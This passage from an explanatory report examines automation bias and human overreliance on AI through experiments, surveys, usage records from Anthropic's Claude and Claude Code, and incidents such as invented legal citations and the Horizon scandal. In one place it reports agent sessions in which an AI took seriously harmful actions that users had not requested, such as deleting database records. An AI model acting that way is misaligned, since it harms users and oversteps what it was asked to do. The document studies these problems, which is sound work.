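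The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The shortcut theory predicts this, but the fact-checkers still gave the AI too little influence over their answers, so checking less does not necessarily mean trusting the AI too much.

In both experiments, people knew much more about the AI's quality than most users do, and their main mistake was to underuse it. Participants in the simulated market who could identify the good system also underused it. Removing the information asymmetry did not produce calibrated trust in any of these cases.

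Underuse reduces accuracy more as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in the fact-checking task, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### Civil servants, and people who know more about AI

Some studies have looked for automation bias among officials and not found it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

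This is good evidence that the officials did not give algorithms special authority, but they could still have followed both kinds of advice too readily. They may also have been unusually wary, because the experiment took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. The effect of a label can also depend on the details of the task. If the Greek teachers had seen only generous marks, that study would have found no effect of the AI label either.

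Knowledge of AI may affect trust in a less straightforward way than professional expertise does. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then leveled off among those who knew the most.

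The participants were members of the public, so the study can't show whether professional expertise protects anyone. It may help explain why studies disagree about the effect of familiarity with technology. The Greek teachers who felt confident with technology may have known enough to find an AI grader credible but not enough to expect its mistakes. This is a guess, because the teachers rated their own skills.

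### How AI can cause errors and still improve results

The best evidence that professionals can benefit from AI comes from breast cancer screening. A Swedish trial randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas.

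Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026. According to Sánchez's summary of the trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 in the standard group. Between screenings, another 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening therefore caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

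This is consistent with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. The trial measured the net effect of AI, which is the number of cancers it helped radiologists find minus any it led them to miss. The AI group had 14 more cancers detected per 10,000 women. If radiologists in that group had missed five cancers because the AI rated the mammograms as low-risk, the AI must have helped them find 19 others that standard reading would have missed. The gains outweighed any such errors, but the trial can't show how many errors there were.

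Whether AI advice helps more than it harms depends mainly on how often it is right. In the X-ray study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. If people responded the same way at any error rate, feedback would improve their overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time. For the students, who were worse at rejecting bad advice, the threshold is about 42%. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, an error rate that a screening program would not knowingly accept.

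Two radiologists working without AI still missed about a quarter of the cancers, so an AI could introduce some new errors and still reduce the total. But the errors would affect different women, and one whose cancer is missed because a radiologist deferred to the AI gains nothing from the cancers it helped find in others. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

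### The ability to check and the habit of checking

Expertise helps people spot wrong answers, at least in their own field. Experienced readers of brain scans rejected false alarms that misled beginners, and qualified X-ray readers lost less accuracy to bad feedback than students did. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, expertise raises *d*, the chance that a check catches the error.

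Expertise doesn't help professionals catch every kind of mistake. DHInsights describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients healed equally often with and without the treatment. The doctors saw these outcomes but did not realize that the treatment was useless, and they seemed no better than laypeople at spotting the AI's errors. To notice the problem, they had to compare healing rates across patients, which takes statistical skill more than medical skill.

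Whether experts will use their ability is less predictable. All the teachers could have counted the right answers, and the AI label affected the longest-serving teachers no less than the others. According to Sánchez, wrong AI advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

Experts may also have more reason than beginners to skip a check, because their time is expensive. If a specialist's time costs $180 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $30. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the specialist would catch 80% of its errors, the check is worthwhile only when a wrong answer would cost more than $1,875. Mistakes in many of the routine outputs that professionals review would not cost that much, although a missed cancer would cost far more.

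Relying on AI may also weaken professionals' own skills over time. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. After AI became a routine part of their work, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, compared with 28.4% before. The study compared two periods without randomization, so differences between the patients could explain some or all of the drop.

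## What people say about trusting AI, and what usage records show

Experiments show how people respond to wrong answers that researchers planted, but not how often people skip checks when using tools they chose in their own lives. Surveys and companies' usage records cover ordinary use, though less directly. Surveys record what people believe or remember about their behavior, and usage records show only what people typed or clicked.

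### How many people say they don't check

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. When asked how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work, 34% of employees said never, 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes or more often.

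The study's summary combines the last two groups and reports that two in three employees rely on AI output without evaluating it. This makes an occasional lapse sound like a habit, because someone who relied on one output without evaluating it and checked all the others would count towards the 66%. On another question, about 56% said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% usually check AI output but have sometimes relied on it without checking.

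People may also have understood "evaluating" differently. Some may count reading an AI-written email before sending it, while others may count only a stricter check, such as comparing its figures with the company's accounts. The survey did not cover whether the unchecked outputs were wrong, how much they mattered, or whether the employee could have checked them, so the 66% does not measure automation bias. More than half of employees (56%) said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, but they could report only mistakes they knew about. Gillespie and colleagues add that people may underreport careless use even in an anonymous survey.

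Comparisons between groups of employees are more informative, because everyone answered the same vague question. Employees who trusted AI more were less likely to evaluate it critically, after adjustment for their knowledge of AI and several other factors. The overtrust account predicts this, but people with better tools may have good reason to trust them more and check them less. Employees under more strain at work reported somewhat more careless use (a correlation of 0.31), as one would expect if people skip checks to save effort.

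Employees with AI training were more likely than others to regularly evaluate AI critically (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). Trained employees use AI more, but the difference in careless or inappropriate use remained after the researchers accounted for that. Training may make people more aware of their own lapses, or more confident about when they can skip a check.

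### Doubting AI and using it anyway

In the same survey, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI, yet 66% used it regularly. American polls show a similar contrast. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. They found that 49% ever use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. But 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and only 16% expected it to be positive.

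These responses conflict less than they seem to, because someone can worry about what AI will do to society and still think it gives good answers. In the poll by Gottfried and colleagues, 28% of adults said chatbots make them better informed, and 5% said chatbots make them less informed. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so those figures equal about 57% and 10% of users. Gillespie and colleagues likewise found that people doubted AI's safety and its effect on society more than its technical ability. Someone's response to a general question about trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they will believe a particular answer.

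The people who doubt AI and those who use it are also partly different groups. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026. In it, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The share was 60% among people more excited than concerned about AI and 21% among those more concerned than excited.

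KFF, a US health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026, and found an even larger gap (KFF, 2026). Among those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 69% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not.

Because 29% of adults had used AI in this way, these figures imply that about 20% of all adults used it and trusted it, while 9% used it without much trust. Another 13% trusted it but had not used it, and 58% neither trusted nor used it. In this poll, using AI without much trust was less than half as common as using it with trust. The poll can't show whether trust or use came first. Trust may lead people to try a chatbot, good experiences may build trust, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using it.

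### How the question changes the answer

The share of users who seem to trust AI health information depends on what pollsters ask. In Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026), 18% of users called the information highly accurate, while 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. The question in West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* had five possible answers, from "strongly trust" to "strongly distrust". Among recent users, 33% trusted the information, including 4% who trusted it strongly, while 33% were neutral and 34% distrusted it.

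| Poll of US adults | Fieldwork | Sample | What the question measured | Answers among users of AI for health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | October 2025 | 5,111 | How accurate the information is | 18% highly accurate |
| West Health-Gallup | October to December 2025 | 5,630 | Trust or distrust in its accuracy | 33% trust it |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Trust in AI to provide reliable health information | 69% a great deal or a fair amount |
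| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | How helpful the information is | 47% extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat |

The polls in the table offer different answer choices and define users differently, so their results don't show that trust rose over a few months. If everyone who chose the neutral answer in the Gallup poll had instead said they trusted AI "a fair amount", the total expressing trust would have been 66%, close to KFF's 69%. Many users seem to hold a lukewarm view that counts as trust in one poll and not in another. West Health's figures also cover people who had used AI in the past 30 days, while KFF's cover those who had used it in the past year.

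The high ratings for helpfulness are weak evidence of accuracy, because medical advice is often a credence good, meaning that people can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Pew Research Center also found that 45% of people who often get health information from chatbots call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. The frequent users may have learned that the information is accurate, but they may also have trusted it from the start or failed to notice its errors.

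### Why people use a source they doubt

Convenience is the most common reason people give. In the Pew Research Center poll, 48% of users called chatbot health information highly convenient, well over twice the share who called it highly accurate. In the KFF poll, 65% of users said wanting quick advice was a major reason for turning to AI. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as a health care provider's, though another 47% called this a minor reason.

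Some people also turn to chatbots because of the cost of seeing a doctor. According to HealthDay (2026), 27% of recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they were unable to pay. KFF found that about a third of users with household incomes below $40,000 gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Without a chatbot, these people might have to guess. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 70% of the time can reasonably doubt each answer and still prefer it to a guess that is right half the time.

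Using a doubtful source is also less risky if a better one follows. In the KFF poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some had probably planned the visit anyway, and KFF did not ask whether they went to check the AI's answer. West Health reports that 14% of recent users skipped a visit because of what an AI told them. Relying on AI in this way could affect their health, but the survey can't show whether they needed the visits.

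Other people may feel safe because they expect to recognize a bad answer. When KFF (2026) polled 2,480 US adults from May 7 to 31, 2026, 56% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether health information from AI chatbots was true or false, as were 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly. The poll did not test whether they could. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback did not become wary of a chatbot that was always wrong.

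KFF suggests that this confidence may explain why few people verify what they find. But the poll asked only social media users how often they verify health information, and 36% of them said they follow up with a doctor at least most of the time. Chatbot users might check more or less often.

### An early survey on financial advice

These polls all ask about AI on its own, but *Consumer Finance and AI* (Packin, 2020) compared it with a human expert. The 800 respondents, recruited through the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, imagined investing either 15% or 60% of their savings. Half read that they had found "a reputable stockbroker", and the other half a "reputable online automated investment advisor". They then rated how confident they were that they had received the best possible recommendation.

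People who read about the automated adviser were more confident, whatever share of their savings was at stake. Packin then told respondents that the investment had lost 30% of its value and asked how likely they were to use the same service again. Those who had read about the automated adviser still said they were more likely to return, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. However, a 30% loss doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because sound investments can also lose money.

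Packin describes the results as automation bias and warns of "the death of the second opinion", but the study doesn't establish either. Respondents had no evidence against the advice, so they could not have ignored any, and nobody asked them whether they would seek a second opinion. Each person read about only one adviser, so nobody chose between advisers. Some people may have preferred the automated adviser because they suspected a stockbroker would earn a commission, which would be a reasonable concern about incentives rather than a belief that machines give better advice.

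The finding about the loss is also statistically uncertain. Packin gives its *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one, as 0.14 but interprets it as 0.14%. If 0.14 is correct, the probability is 14%, and chance is a plausible explanation. Packin also acknowledges that people who earn money by answering online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than the general public.

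The study is most useful as evidence that some people favored automated advice before modern chatbots existed. But it records what people said about an imaginary investment. Looking at what people do while using an AI helps show whether they check its work.

### Checking inside a conversation

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in January 2026. An AI model checked each conversation for 11 user behaviors that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal or verifying a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or a working app.

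Users gave Claude more direction in conversations with an artifact than in those without one, but they questioned the results less. The table shows the differences.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
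| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People were slightly less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it produced an artifact, even though they were more likely to refine the work. Across the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely as others to include such questions. Longer conversations give people more chances to ask them, so one would expect more questions when Claude produces an artifact.

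Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may see no need to question polished work because it looks finished, much as fluent wording can make an answer seem accurate. Factual accuracy may matter less in tasks that produce artifacts, such as designing an app's layout. Or users may check the work outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

The last explanation seriously weakens the case for treating the drop as evidence of automation bias. Running a program is usually a better test than asking Claude whether it works, but the index counts a user who runs the program without mentioning it as not having checked, and a user who asks Claude to explain its reasoning as having questioned it. The index therefore measures how often people express doubt to Claude, which may differ considerably from how often they check its work.

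The sample also leaves out many of the people most likely to accept an answer unchecked, such as those who asked one question, copied the answer and left, because it includes only conversations with several exchanges. Anthropic notes that its users in early 2026 were probably early adopters already comfortable with AI, and that the differences are correlations. A better test of whether polish makes people less critical would compare artifacts of the same kind with and without a polished appearance.

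### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, come closer to showing what users decide. Claude Code can run commands on a user's computer, and in one mode it asks for permission before each command. It can also present a plan for approval before starting work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

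Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This weakens the inference, because users could approve about 97% of commands whether they caught nearly every dangerous one or almost none. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and users approve 9,700 in total, including nine of the dangerous ones. If they had stopped all ten, they would have approved 9,691, or 96.9%.

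The contrast with plans is more informative because it suggests that users don't defer to Claude about everything. A plan describes in ordinary language what Claude is about to do, and users are the best judges of whether they want that. They may reject a plan without finding an error in it, simply because they prefer another approach. A command can be much harder to judge, especially for someone who relies on Claude because they don't know how to write the command themselves.

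Users also have more to gain from reading a plan than a command, because one bad plan can waste hours of work. Commands arrive by the dozens or even hundreds each day. If a developer's time costs $90 an hour, spending ten seconds reading a command costs 25 cents. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the developer would recognize 80% of those, reading is worthwhile only when a dangerous command would do more than about $310 in damage. By that estimate, it would be reasonable to skip the check where Claude can damage only a scratch file, but not where it can delete a company's customer records.

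Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate excludes these sessions, so it covers only people who still receive prompts. They may be more cautious than those who have turned prompts off.

### The test with a dangerous command

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic used a research company to hire 1,053 testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Testers stopped it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

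This result is much stronger evidence than the 97%, because the researchers knew that approval was the wrong response. The command was also on the screen, so testers who could understand it had the evidence they needed. The decline over a session resembles the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and testers may have learned from a long run of harmless prompts that reading them was pointless. Some of the decline could also have occurred because people who click faster were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

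Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may never have intended to read the prompts, and others may have read the command but lacked the knowledge to judge what it would do. The approvals alone don't distinguish between these possibilities.

The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment where nobody's files were at risk. A tester paid to finish a coding task there could reasonably approve almost anything. The testers did know that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which may have made them more careful than usual. Developers would probably stop dangerous commands more often in their own work than these testers did, but the study can't show how much more often.

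Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these figures, and used them to justify replacing human approval with an automated check by default. The figures may still be right, but an independent study of developers working on their own code would be more convincing.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects that its safety systems had already flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on a scale where deleting records from a live database counts as serious. Unlike the approval rate, this figure connects human review with bad outcomes. But flagged sessions are not typical, so it doesn't measure how often users in general let harmful actions through. It also doesn't show whether the users in these sessions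 had read what they approved.

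## Incidents in which people acted on wrong machine output

Usage records rarely show whether a person read what they approved or could have caught a mistake in it. When a wrong output does serious harm, a tribunal, an inquiry or a doctor sometimes reconstructs what the person saw, what the provider knew and what anyone could have checked. In the four cases below, checking the output ranged in difficulty from clicking a link to work that no defendant could have done alone.

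### Air Canada's refund advice

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada offers reduced fares to people traveling because of a death in the family. The website's chatbot wrote that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after the trip. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page on the same website that stated the correct rule.

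Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 in total and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. The following February, an Air Canada employee admitted the chatbot had provided "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

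Moffatt's behavior still probably counts as weak automation bias, because the contrary evidence was one click away and in plain language. The law firm Lerners states in its summary that Moffatt did not read the linked page, although this is not in the ruling. Suppose reading the page would have taken two minutes, worth $1 at $30 an hour, with an 80% chance of noticing the contradiction. With about $650 at stake, the check was worthwhile if the chatbot was wrong more than about once in 500 answers.

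Few customers would have seen the link as a check, though, because people expect a link in an answer to give more detail, not to contradict it. Moffatt was not generally careless either, and phoned the airline the same day to ask how large the discount would be. An employee quoted about $380 each way, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late applications. The tribunal was also answering a different question from the psychologists', since a person can act reasonably in law and still overlook available evidence.

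Information asymmetry also played some part. Air Canada knew its own policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it before any customer relied on them, but Moffatt could not know how often the chatbot got policies wrong. The ruling does not establish whether the airline knew about this error before Moffatt complained. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released later that month, so the chatbot may have been giving scripted answers, one of which was wrong.

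### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him. After reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), he had looked for advice on cutting out chloride but found only advice on cutting out sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt for three months with sodium bromide he bought online, and it poisoned him.

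During his first day in the hospital, he had hallucinations and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He improved over three weeks of treatment and was still stable two weeks after leaving.

The doctors did not have the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what answer he got. He told them he had read that bromide can replace chloride, though they think this probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This test makes his account more believable, but his conversation could have gone differently.

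How to classify the case depends on the missing conversation. If the chatbot recommended bromide as a food ingredient, the man made a commission error by following its advice. If he asked a general question about chemistry, the answer may have been correct, and he may have wrongly inferred that he could eat the substitute. If the answer warned about eating bromide, he disregarded part of it and so was not deferring to the chatbot.

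In any of these versions, he could probably have found evidence against the plan. Bromide poisoning has long been well documented. Doctors once thought it contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions, and US regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989. Since he was able to search the literature on salt, he could also have looked up whether sodium bromide is safe to eat, or asked a pharmacist. Later he had warning signs, including fatigue, insomnia and unusual thirst, but few people would connect these with a salt substitute, and bromide can itself impair thinking.

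Automation bias is therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation. The man had the idea of eliminating chloride before he consulted ChatGPT. He was surprised to find no literature supporting it, but he went ahead anyway. Someone so determined might have found a dangerous substitute without AI.

When asked about the case for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which users should not rely on its output as a sole source. OpenAI clearly knew that answers could be wrong, but there is no public evidence that it knew about this particular answer. A general disclaimer does little to reduce the information asymmetry, because it applies equally to good and bad answers and gives users no idea how often the bad ones occur.

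### Court filings that cite invented cases

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. It became the best-known example of a mistake that has since turned up in courts around the world. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that address the mistake. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) put his count at 149 cases in June 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by late November 2026.

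Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In some cases the judge may only have issued a warning, so the total isn't a count of punishments. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, says the database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

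A lawyer can easily check whether a cited case exists by using a free online tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article. The tool would expose a wholly invented case in moments, though finding out whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument takes a careful read. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, notes that US court rules and professional guidance make the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tool produced the citations.

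These lawyers had both the evidence and the training to use it, so weak automation bias fits many of their cases well. But some may have suspected that a citation was fake and chosen not to check it, which is not really trusting the machine. The judge in *Mata* found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance", which means deliberately not finding out.

Lawyers may also have less incentive to check citations than one would expect. By Vaquill's count, the median payment was $3,000 in US cases involving lawyers where the database records an amount. If checking 20 citations takes 40 minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, the check costs $200. A lawyer who cared only about the payment would find that worthwhile if the chance of a court catching a fake were above one in 15. Most lawyers also care about their reputations and their clients, who may lose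 a case because of the mistake, so their threshold should be much lower.

Information asymmetry explains more of the cases involving people who represented themselves than of those involving lawyers. Since 2023 it has been hard for a lawyer to remain unaware that AI systems invent cases, but a tenant fighting an eviction may never have heard of the problem. The tenant can check citations with the same free tool, but must first learn that the tool exists and that a realistic citation might be fake.

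Lawyers can also lack information about the product they use. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal research tools, which look up real documents before answering. A lawyer who avoided ChatGPT and paid for a product from a trusted legal publisher could have thought that was enough. Others may hardly notice that they are using AI. A Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) describes a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case, apparently taken from an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

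The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Part of the decline may disappear as older decisions are added to the database. The total rose by 150 between mid-October and late November, but only 117 cases had been logged for the whole fourth quarter by then, so some of the added cases were from earlier quarters.

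Even if the decline is real, it may be because AI systems invent fewer cases, not because lawyers check more carefully. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Hicks describes tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. A lookup tool that only confirms that cited cases exist will not catch these errors.

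### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The most harmful of the four cases involved Horizon, ordinary accounting software with no AI, which the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. A company that is now part of Fujitsu developed it. Postmasters, who ran branches under contract, were liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they repay it and often prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

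Many of the shortfalls that Horizon showed did not exist. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in Horizon sometimes created false losses. Some Fujitsu employees had known this before the first branches started using the system, and some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands responsible for losses. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025.

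The law made it easier for this to go on. The UK Ministry of Justice sets out the history in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A 1984 law required anyone using a computer record as evidence in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. From 2000, the courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If a defendant could show that the software might have been faulty, the prosecution had to prove that it had been working properly.

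Postmasters had little chance of showing that Horizon was faulty, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the best evidence. An article in Computer Weekly explains that the presumption left defendants to account for Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. The prosecution treated those shortfalls as proof of a crime.

Each postmaster saw only one branch's accounts, where an unexplained loss could have been a bug, a mistake at the counter or a theft by an assistant. The Post Office could have seen the pattern, because it received complaints from across the country, starting almost as soon as branches had Horizon. About 555 claimants eventually sued together, and a judge accepted their main arguments in 2019, two decades after the Post Office introduced Horizon.

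There is a reasonable case for some presumption of this kind, because computers produce evidence in huge numbers of routine cases, such as driving offenses, and proving each time that the machine worked would be slow and expensive. But the output of a computer that is right nearly all the time can still be poor evidence of a crime, because a court needs to know how often the computer is right when it shows a loss, and that can be far less often than it is right overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system keeps correct accounts for 9,980 of 10,000 branches and shows false shortfalls at the other 20. If postmasters steal money at 20 of the 9,980 branches, the system will also show 20 real shortfalls, so half of the shortfalls it shows will be false.

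Many of the postmasters distrusted Horizon and complained about it for years, so automation bias does not describe them. Information asymmetry better explains the courts' mistakes, because judges and juries could not directly inspect the system and the Post Office told them Horizon's data was reliable. They may also have been too ready to believe a computer over a person, but they were legally required to start by presuming that the computer was working correctly.

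The Post Office is harder to classify. Employees who sincerely believed Horizon despite hearing the complaints may have shown strong automation bias, but those who knew about the bugs and insisted that the data was reliable were misleading other people. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has reserved the detailed evidence on who knew what for later volumes, which it will publish together after giving the people it criticizes a chance to respond.

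In January 2025, the government asked for views on changing the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Lord Beamish complained in a House of Lords debate in March 2026 that this "absurdity" was still in place (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The legal charity JUSTICE wants prosecutors to meet set requirements before using computer evidence, and its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) argues that the spread of AI makes this more important. An AI system could put defendants in an even weaker position than Horizon did if its own developers cannot explain why it produced a particular output.

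### How the four cases compare

All four incidents belong in the "output is wrong" column of the earlier table, though the bromide case is uncertain. They differ mainly in how easily the person affected could have found the error.

| Case | What the person saw | What the provider or deployer knew | Possible check | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Advice to claim the discount after traveling | The correct policy, but perhaps not the chatbot's error | One click on a link in the reply | Weak automation bias, though an understandable lapse |
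| Bromide | Unknown, but probably that bromide can replace chloride | That answers can be wrong, but perhaps not this one | Looking up whether sodium bromide is safe to eat | Unclear, partly the man's own theory |
| Invented citations | Realistic references to court cases | That AI systems invent cases, as most lawyers also knew after 2023 | A free search for each citation | Weak automation bias or deliberate neglect by lawyers, partly missing information for others |
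| Horizon | Shortfalls in a branch's accounts | That the system could create false losses | Almost none for a single defendant or court | Information asymmetry, made worse by the legal presumption |

### Why incidents can't show how common the problem is

These cases were recorded because something went wrong. Doctors do not write case reports about people who got good advice from a chatbot, so even thousands of incidents would not show how often trusting AI leads to a good result.

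The database of invented citations has the same limitation, although it is much larger. Its 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 filings prepared with AI, but only 0.02% of ten million, and nobody knows how many such filings there are. Charlotin told Robert that "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". That could well be right, but a count of failures isn't enough to tell.

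Incidents also lack a comparison group. An airline employee might have given Moffatt the same wrong advice by phone, and lawyers cited cases wrongly before they had chatbots. Determining whether AI made these errors more common requires knowing how often similar people make them without it. The experiments with planted errors can compare error rates with and without AI, although with lower stakes and in less realistic settings.

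The checks look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. Readers of the Moffatt case know that the linked page contradicted the chatbot's answer. Moffatt was in a hurry to get to Ontario, and the link was one of many on the airline's website. Reading nearly any of the others would have wasted his time.

The mix of recorded incidents is also skewed, because an error can be recorded only if somebody finds it. An invented court case is among the easiest AI errors to expose, since an opposing lawyer who searches for it will find nothing. If a chatbot's poor advice about a herbal capsule leaves someone feeling slightly worse for a year, neither the user nor a doctor may suspect the chatbot. Collections of incidents therefore probably contain too many errors that users could have caught, which look like automation bias, and too few that users had no way to detect.

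## Experiments on ways to reduce overreliance

Incidents show that people follow wrong AI output, but not whether a warning or a different design would have stopped them. Experiments can test this by giving a remedy to some people and not to others. Some remedies, such as warnings that the AI makes mistakes, prompt people to check its output. These should help most with automation bias, where people could find the error but don't look. Others, such as explanations, give people information to check the output with, and should help most when people have too little information to judge an answer. Payment for accuracy, accuracy labels and verification buttons all helped somewhat in the experiments already described.

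A remedy also has to leave people willing to accept the AI's correct answers. Switching the AI off would end overreliance, but people would lose its help.

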